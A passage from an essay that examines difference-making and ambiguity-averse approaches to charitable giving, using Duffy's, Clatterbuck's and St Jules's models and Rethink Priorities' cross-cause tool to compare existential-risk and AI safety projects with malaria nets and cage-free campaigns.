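The second argument of Greaves and colleagues involves two donors, Rio and Renzo. Each can choose Safe, which saves two lives but does a small harm worth *x* lives, or Risky, which saves either four lives or none. The two Risky projects are linked so that exactly one of them will succeed. If both donors choose Risky, they are certain to save four lives between them. But each is averse to achieving nothing, so both choose Safe and together save the equivalent of 4 − 2*x* lives. At the exponent of 1.54, they would do this even if *x* were 0.5, saving the equivalent of three lives instead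 of four.

Donors can also reach a bad joint result because they disagree about the probabilities, have false beliefs about each other or can't communicate. Rio and Renzo have none of these problems. If donors are risk-neutral and share values and probabilities, they all agree on the best combination of choices, and none of them gains by choosing differently.

Greaves and colleagues concede that this argument isn't conclusive. In another of their examples, two donors who care only about the world still reach a worse result because one is more risk-averse than the other, so wanting to make a difference oneself isn't the only attitude that can cause the problem. But Rio and Renzo have identical attitudes and still fail, and I'm reluctant to blame that on anything except those attitudes.

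### One donor among a thousand

The expected number of lives lost by choosing the safe option grows with the number of donors. Suppose 1,000 people each face Duffy's opening choice, and their gambles succeed or fail independently. If each has the moderate aversion, they all choose the safe option and together save about 9,900 people. If they all gambled, they would save 12,000 on average, with about a one in three chance of saving fewer than 9,900. If they applied the same aversion to their combined total, they would gamble, because the gambles would score about 10,600 and the safe options about 9,900.

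Existential risk doesn't average out like this, because the donors are all trying to avert the same catastrophe. Suppose a field has a 1% chance of averting it, no chance of backfiring, and 1,000 equal donors who each supply a thousandth of that chance. Scoring each donor separately with the exponent of 1.54 and adding up the results gives about a fortieth of the score for the field as a whole. The total therefore depends on how many people gave the money, which makes no difference to anyone it might save. This is a strong reason not to apply DMREU to each donor separately.

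Even when the whole field is scored together, its score can still be negative, as it is if the field also has a 0.2% chance of causing an equally bad catastrophe. If success remains five times as likely as harm, the field would need about an 11% chance of averting the catastrophe before this donor would support it.

Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* for its Cross-Cause Fund describes risk-averse worldviews that penalize a chance of having no impact or doing harm. Rethink Priorities applies these worldviews to each recipient fund's range of possible effects, which avoids judging every small gift separately. But it also warns that one bad action can damage related work, and that this may matter most for AI grantmakers because several groups are trying to influence policy in the same places.

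### Clatterbuck's defenses

Clatterbuck has since offered two defenses of difference-making risk aversion. First, it may be a useful rule for people who ultimately care about the whole world, because a donor can estimate what malaria nets will add but has little idea how much value the world will contain afterwards. Second, the coin example needs a special background, because B dominates A only if the world would have been better on heads than on tails by at least 10 and at most 10 + *x*. She thinks giving to malaria nets rather than existential-risk work probably isn't dominated.

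She is right that the coin example doesn't settle that choice, although Tarsney's argument about background uncertainty might. But knowing more about your own effects is only a reason to focus on them, which a risk-neutral donor can do without being averse to achieving nothing. Clatterbuck herself doubts that the rule often leads to the best overall results. It seems particularly unreliable for one donor among many, because it doesn't take into account what the others are doing.

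Her other defense is that making a difference may be valuable in itself. We judge a drunk driver who kills a child more harshly than one who gets home safely, though both took the same risk, so perhaps actually causing good also matters more than making it more likely. Greaves and colleagues show the danger of this idea with an example in which Jacinta jumps into a pond to save a child before Abdullah, who is better placed to do it, has the chance. Jacinta gets to be the rescuer, but the child gets a worse rescue than Abdullah would have given.

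Clatterbuck also suggests that improvement may have value of its own, just as a life that goes from misery to happiness seems better than one that goes the other way. That may be so, but it gives a donor no reason to care whether her own money caused the improvement, since one paid for by someone else is still an improvement.

The version of this view that works best for a donor in a large field is about the difference a community makes. Clatterbuck imagines humanity devoting all its resources to preventing an AI catastrophe that was never going to happen, and calls this a tragic waste. A donor can share that reaction without wanting personal credit. But it supports caution about what the whole community achieves, and would let an individual fund a long shot if enough other people were funding safer work. Greaves and colleagues ask why the community shouldn't then include everyone, which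 would make the view start to resemble ordinary concern for the world.

### Changing the comparison

St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, is sympathetic to the attitude but objects to treating inaction as the default. Almost any action might change who gets hit by a tornado. If the chance of a tornado is 50% whether or not a donor acts, but the tornado would occur in different circumstances in each case, acting might cause a tornado or prevent one. A difference-making donor gives more weight to causing a tornado than to preventing one and so doesn't act, although the chance of a tornado is the same either way.

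The default also causes problems between funders. Suppose another funder is backing a project that could do huge good or huge harm. If you persuade that funder to choose something safer, you might be responsible for losing the benefit, so your aversion to doing harm can lead you not to intervene.

One of St Jules's remedies is to give less than proportional weight to very large gains and losses, for example by using the arctangent of the difference. The project with a billion units at stake either way then has a tiny positive score, because its gain is more likely than its loss, though a certain gain of a single unit would still score far higher. The remedy therefore avoids the result that a project with positive expected value is worse than nothing, at least when the possible gain and loss are equally large. It doesn't help Rio and Renzo, who would still choose Safe.

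Another remedy is to sort each option's possible results from worst to best, including those of doing nothing, before comparing them. In the coin example, doing nothing gives 0 and 10, A gives 10 and 20, and B gives 10 and 20 + *x*. A now improves on doing nothing by 10 in both positions, while B improves on it by 10 in the first and 10 + *x* in the second, so the donor correctly chooses B. Sorting also removes the tornado problem. St Jules notes that it makes a donor sensitive to the welfare of people she doesn't affect, and that it gives up some of what made difference-making appealing.

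Sorting the results still doesn't lead Rio and Renzo to the better outcome. If Renzo chooses Risky, the results without Rio are 0 and 4. If Rio chooses Safe, both results improve by 2 − *x*. If he chooses Risky, both become 4, so the worse result improves by 4 and the better one by 0. Rio is averse to uneven improvements, so he chooses Safe again.

St Jules also considers using each option in turn as the default. This can favor long shots even more than risk neutrality does. If a donor can either save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million, the safe option has a small chance of saving almost a million fewer lives than the long shot. A risk-averse donor gives that shortfall extra weight. Someone who turned to difference-making to avoid betting on tiny probabilities could therefore end up with a stronger reason to bet on them.

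## When the odds are uncertain and a project might backfire

The commenter who objected that nobody can observe an averted catastrophe thought donors should judge a project by the probabilities as they see them when they decide. For example, a research paper might inspire a stranger to make the breakthrough that saves everyone, and its author would never find out. On this view, lowering the chance of a catastrophe has value even if the catastrophe was never going to happen.

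Duffy's third difference-making model, expected difference made (EDM), credits projects in this way. If a donor knew how much a project would change the probability of catastrophe, she could multiply that change by the value that preventing the catastrophe would save. She doesn't know, so Duffy produces many estimates of the product and gives extra weight to the worst of them. In general form,

$$EDM=\sum_i w_i\,\Delta p_i\,V_i$$

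Here $\Delta p_i$ is the fall in the probability of catastrophe in estimate $i$, $V_i$ is the value at stake, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and are larger for worse estimates. If the project backfires, $\Delta p_i$ is negative. A donor who weights all the estimates equally gets the expected value. The score can't fall below zero, however pessimistic the weights are, unless the project raises the risk in some of the estimates.

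Suppose a project has an 81% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 50,000, so its chance of averting a catastrophe is about 1 in 62,000. A donor who follows DMREU with an exponent of 1.54 applies her risk function to the 1 in 62,000 chance and values the project at about 1/390 of its expected gain. If she follows EDM, she applies the same function to the 81% and values the project at 89% of its expected gain. The power function is a stand-in for Duffy's ambiguity weights, but any similar function would produce a large gap between the two valuations.

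### How the two profiles separate

The table gives Duffy's scores with ambiguity aversion.

| Project | Risk-neutral | EDM, lower ambiguity aversion | EDM, higher ambiguity aversion | REU, higher ambiguity aversion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Risky existential-risk project, long period | 5.0 | 3.7 | −5.1 | −4.2 |
| Conservative existential-risk project, long period | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Shrimp, ammonia | 3.2 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
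| Risky existential-risk project, short period | 3.2 | 1.7 | −3.1 | −2.2 |
| Hens, cage-free campaigns | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Conservative existential-risk project, short period | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Malaria nets | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

At the lower level of ambiguity aversion, the risky long-period project loses about 95% of its value, and the conservative one is worth eight times as much as the risky one. At the higher level, the risky project is worse than doing nothing, while the conservative project keeps more than half its value. The conservative project is then worth about 40 times as much as cage-free campaigns, a slightly higher ratio than for a risk-neutral donor. With the short period, it is worth about half as much as the campaigns.

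Duffy also adds ambiguity aversion to REU, because its results vary a good deal with her assumptions about background risk and how well the projects work. With this addition, the risky long-period project falls from 4.3 to −4.2, while the conservative one falls only from 3.9 to 3.6. A donor who cares about the whole world but distrusts her estimate of a project's average effect has a reason to prefer the conservative project, because in some of her estimates the risky one makes the worst outcome more likely. In her summary for Rethink Priorities, Duffy concludes that existential-risk work can do well under both models if it is likely to have an effect and unlikely to backfire.

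### Two probabilities or one?

The conservative long-period project scores 4.4 under EDM and −3.8 under DMREU. Much of the gap arises because in EDM the donor is cautious about whether the project lowers the risk, but not about whether the catastrophe would have happened anyway. She could multiply these two probabilities into one small probability, and then it is hard to see why she should be cautious about only one of them.

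When Rethink Priorities later built a tool for comparing causes, a commenter similarly asked why it has probability distributions over probabilities. The team agreed that the two layers reduce to a single probability and said it had kept them separate for clarity. The separation is harmless for a risk-neutral donor, but for an ambiguity-averse one it can determine whether a project is worth funding. Clatterbuck's list of possible approaches to ambiguity includes the view that ambiguity aversion reduces to risk aversion about outcomes. A donor who accepts that view will struggle to defend EDM as a separate theory.

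The best defense of ambiguity aversion is that some probabilities have much less evidence behind them than others. Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, describes becoming more ambiguity-averse while working on these models. She realized that the case for existential-risk work might rest on a one-in-a-million chance of making a difference, and that she couldn't tell this from one in 100,000 or one in a billion. Expected value differs by a factor of 10,000 across that range. This is a good reason to distrust the calculation's result, but a weaker reason to lean toward the worst estimates, since the true chance could just as easily be higher than her guess.

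### Counting only the next few generations

Much of this uncertainty concerns the far future, so Duffy excluded the far future from a second study. She counted only people who will live in the next 120 to 180 years, a period based on the likely lifespans of her hypothetical grandchildren and great-great-grandchildren. She assumed that population and quality of life would stay at about today's level or rise slightly, and she did not count the effects on animals of preventing a catastrophe.

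Duffy set up twelve scenarios for existential-risk projects that each cost $100 million. The scenarios vary in the chance that a project has any effect, the chance that an effect is good, how much a success reduces the risk, and how large a backfire is compared with a success. If a project has a 20% chance of having an effect and any effect has a 55% chance of being good, the project has an 11% chance of helping, a 9% chance of doing harm and an 80% chance of doing nothing. If both chances are 90% instead, it has an 81% chance of helping and the same 9% chance of doing harm.

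A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point. The last two columns show scores on Duffy's logarithmic scale at the higher level of ambiguity aversion.

| Scenario | Chance of helping / harming | Basis points cut per $1 billion, if it works | DALYs per $1,000, risk-neutral | EDM | REU |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 11% / 9% | 0.5–5 | 13 | −1.1 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 11% / 9% | 1–10 | 47 | −1.4 | −0.5 |
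| 9 | 11% / 9% | 50–150 | 806 | −2.6 | −1.8 |
| 12 | 11% / 9% | 500–1,000 | 6,320 | −3.5 | −2.6 |
| 3 | 49.5% / 40.5% | 0.5–5 | 88 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 49.5% / 40.5% | 1–10 | 200 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 49.5% / 40.5% | 5–15 | 422 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 81% / 9% | 0.5–5 | 188 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 81% / 9% | 1–10 | 374 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 81% / 9% | 5–15 | 844 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 81% / 9% | 50–150 | 8,525 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
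| 11 | 81% / 9% | 500–1,000 | 67,125 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Malaria nets | | | 19.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Hens, cage-free campaigns | | | 1,132 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Duffy considers scenarios 10 to 12 implausible. Clatterbuck notes that existential-risk researchers typically expect an effective project to cut risk by 0.1 to 10 basis points per $1 billion, far less than those scenarios assume.

For a risk-neutral donor, a project must cut existential risk by about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion, on average, to be ten times as good as malaria nets. A rough calculation gives nearly the same figure. Eight billion people living for 150 years is 1.2 trillion years of life, so cutting the risk by one basis point saves 120 million years on average. At a cost of $1 billion, that is 120 years per $1,000, and a cut of 1.5 basis points saves about 180 years per $1,000. Ten times the figure for nets is 191 years per $1,000.

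Existential-risk work can therefore compete with global health even without counting benefits to the far future. In scenario 6, it averts about 20 times as many DALYs as malaria nets, but only a third as many as cage-free campaigns. It does not avert more than those campaigns in any of the nine scenarios that Duffy thinks possible. This comparison depends on how much a hen's welfare counts. With Duffy's much lower welfare range for hens, the campaigns avert 73 DALYs per $1,000, and existential-risk work averts more in seven of the nine scenarios.

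### Why a project that often does harm can survive

At the higher level of ambiguity aversion, only the four projects with an 11% chance of helping score below zero, and they do so even when the cut in risk is larger. Scenario 12 has the lowest EDM score in the table, even though it is worth more than 300 times as much as nets to a risk-neutral donor. Scenarios 3, 5 and 8 have a 40.5% chance of doing harm and still score above zero.

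This is puzzling at first, because success is 1.22 times as likely as harm in both groups. Part of the explanation is that Duffy assumes smaller backfires for the projects that are likely to have an effect, at 0.1 to 0.6 times the size of a success instead of 0.1 to 1.0 times. But the 80% chance of doing nothing matters more. To illustrate this, suppose a success is worth 1 and the average backfire costs 0.4 for the projects that usually do nothing and 0.3 for the others. The power function with an exponent of 1.54 then gives these values:

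| Chance of helping / harming | Expected value | Value to the cautious donor |
|---|---:|---:|
| 11% / 9% | 0.074 | −0.021 |
| 49.5% / 40.5% | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 81% / 9% | 0.78 | 0.68 |

When a project usually does nothing, all of its successes are in the best 11% of the estimates, and the cautious donor gives them only 30% of their normal weight. When a project succeeds about half the time, she gives its successes 68% of their normal weight. Even if the harm from a backfire were 0.3 instead of 0.4, the value of the first project would still be slightly below zero.

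The size of backfires matters more for projects with nearly even odds. If a backfire did as much damage as a success did good, the 49.5% project would fall from 0.17 to −0.21, while the 81% project would still score 0.59. Duffy lists the limit on backfires among the assumptions that favor existential-risk work, along with the fairly high chance that $100 million has any effect.

Difference-making risk aversion counts more heavily against projects that might backfire. Seven of the projects have a 45% chance that any effect is harmful. Under DMREU and WLU, even the low level of risk aversion that Duffy tested makes all seven worse than doing nothing. Most of the projects with an 81% chance of helping are still at least as good as doing nothing.

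Duffy also reports that avoid-the-worst risk aversion makes existential-risk work more cost-effective relative to other causes in this study. Her scores don't seem to show this when compared with risk neutrality. Moving from risk neutrality to REU without ambiguity aversion lowers scenario 6 from 2.6 to 1.7, while nets stay at 1.3 and hens at 3.1, so scenario 6 goes from about 20 times as cost-effective as nets to about 2.5 times. Her description fits if the comparison is with DMREU, where scenario 6 scores roughly zero.

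### AI projects in the cross-cause model

Duffy did not model an AI project in either study. Rethink Priorities came closer in November 2023 with its cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, a public tool Duffy helped build. The user enters a range for each uncertain quantity, and the tool runs 150,000 simulations. In each, an existential-risk project may prevent a catastrophe, cause one or make no difference. The team thought any AI project that might reduce risk might also raise it, and by default included a "nontrivial" chance that it would raise it.

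The tool includes two projects on AI misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The small-scale project lowers existential risk by between 0.01 and 0.55 basis points. The megaproject costs at least $8 billion and has a 3% chance of success. One commenter calculated that the megaproject reduces existential risk by about 0.6% over the next century, for $8 billion to $20 billion. If that means 0.6 percentage points, the reduction is between 3 and 7.5 basis points per $1 billion, about as much as in scenarios 6 and 7. If it means 0.6% of a 10% risk, the reduction is less than one basis point per $1 billion.

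Several commenters disputed these settings. One thought $8 billion should buy a much better chance of success than 3%. Rethink Priorities replied that alignment might be too hard for any amount of money to solve, or easy enough that the money wouldn't be needed, and that getting AI developers to adopt a solution would be difficult. But the team conceded that a few billion dollars would probably "shake things up", so the project should perhaps have a higher chance of having some effect and a lower chance of that effect being good. Another commenter was surprised that the megaproject was more likely to fail than the small project, and expected more money to make both success and backfire more likely, which the team also accepted.

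A third commenter noticed that preventing natural disasters came out about as cost-effective as the AI projects. The team replied that it had very little trust in the default settings because its members had been unable to agree on them. The defaults are also several years old, and the field has changed a great deal since.

Suppose a cautious donor applies the tool's 1.54 exponent to a project with a 3% chance of success, where a backfire would be as large as a success. She should reject the project if its chance of backfiring is above about 0.3%, so success would have to be about ten times as likely as harm. A risk-neutral donor needs success only to be more likely than harm. This is an inference from the tool's settings, not Duffy's own result, but it suggests that the megaproject resembles her risky profile more than her conservative one.

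A project with a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting extinction affects the outcome in only one or two of 150,000 simulations, and if it backfires in those, the average is negative. With a long future included, the team found that the result switched between positive and negative from one run to the next and stabilized only after billions of simulations. Even then, the result depends on the backfire probability the modeler chose.

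The team also warned that its tool treats all inputs as independent. If projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity spreads quickly through space, their expected value could be hugely negative. Such a link seems possible for AI, since very rapid progress could both make safety work harder to steer and speed up expansion into space.

### How large the risk is and which way the work pushes

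Estimates of the risk vary widely. A commenter on the tool cited the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experienced forecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% and subject experts put it at 6%. Those figures are now old and cover every cause of extinction, including AI. Another commenter suggested a total existential risk of perhaps 30%, mostly from AI systems or small groups taking control while intelligent life continues. The tool leaves out such outcomes because, apart from extinction, it counts only less severe catastrophes.

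The tool measures a project by the proportion of the risk it removes, so the project's expected value is six times as high if the risk is 6% as it is if the risk is 1%. That adds about 0.8 to a score on Duffy's scale. But a backfire also does six times as much harm. Under EDM, multiplying every estimate by six can't turn a negative score into a positive one. So if an ambiguity-averse donor doubts that a project helps, evidence that AI is more dangerous makes the project look worse to her, unless it also changes her view of the project's odds.

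In her talk, Clatterbuck ranked some kinds of AI work by how well they suit risk-averse donors, and stressed that the ranking was speculative. She put governance and evaluations (tests of what AI systems can do) first. She thought a pause in AI development was somewhat riskier, because it might let malicious developers get ahead. She put designing new capabilities for AI agents last, saying it could have a high expected value but did poorly under the other attitudes.

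Duffy illustrates this with pandemic prevention. It would be hard to cause extinction with protective equipment and air filters, and they keep people healthy even if no extreme pandemic arrives. Searching for dangerous viruses, or engineering them to prepare vaccines, might have a far higher expected value but could be disastrous if the results reached people who would misuse them.

AI governance doesn't seem to belong in the same category as air filters. Clatterbuck argues that an action is more predictable when it changes one part of a system that we understand, and less predictable when it depends on how people will react. Her example is a law to prevent nuclear war, which might make war more likely. AI regulation also depends on how companies and rival governments react, so it should count as fairly ambiguous by her test. Evaluations fit her most predictable category better because running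 a test changes little by itself, although a dangerous system that passed might reach the public sooner.

A pause also illustrates an objection from St Jules, who says that some of his arguments against difference-making risk aversion apply to ambiguity aversion too. A donor who declines to fund a campaign for a pause scores her inaction at zero, as if it were safe. But continued AI development also has uncertain effects on the risk. If she treated the pause as the default and continued development as the action, the same caution could lead her to support the pause.

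Clatterbuck adds that ambiguity-averse donors should be willing to pay for research that reduces their uncertainty. In the illustration above, a project with an 11% chance of helping and a 9% chance of doing harm has an expected value of 0.074. If research could show in advance what the project would do, a donor would fund it only if it would help, and its expected value would rise to 0.11. For the cautious donor, the value would rise from −0.021 to 0.033, so she would be willing to fund the project if the research was favorable. No real study of an AI safety project could be that reliable, so these figures are an upper limit on what the research is worth, before subtracting its cost.
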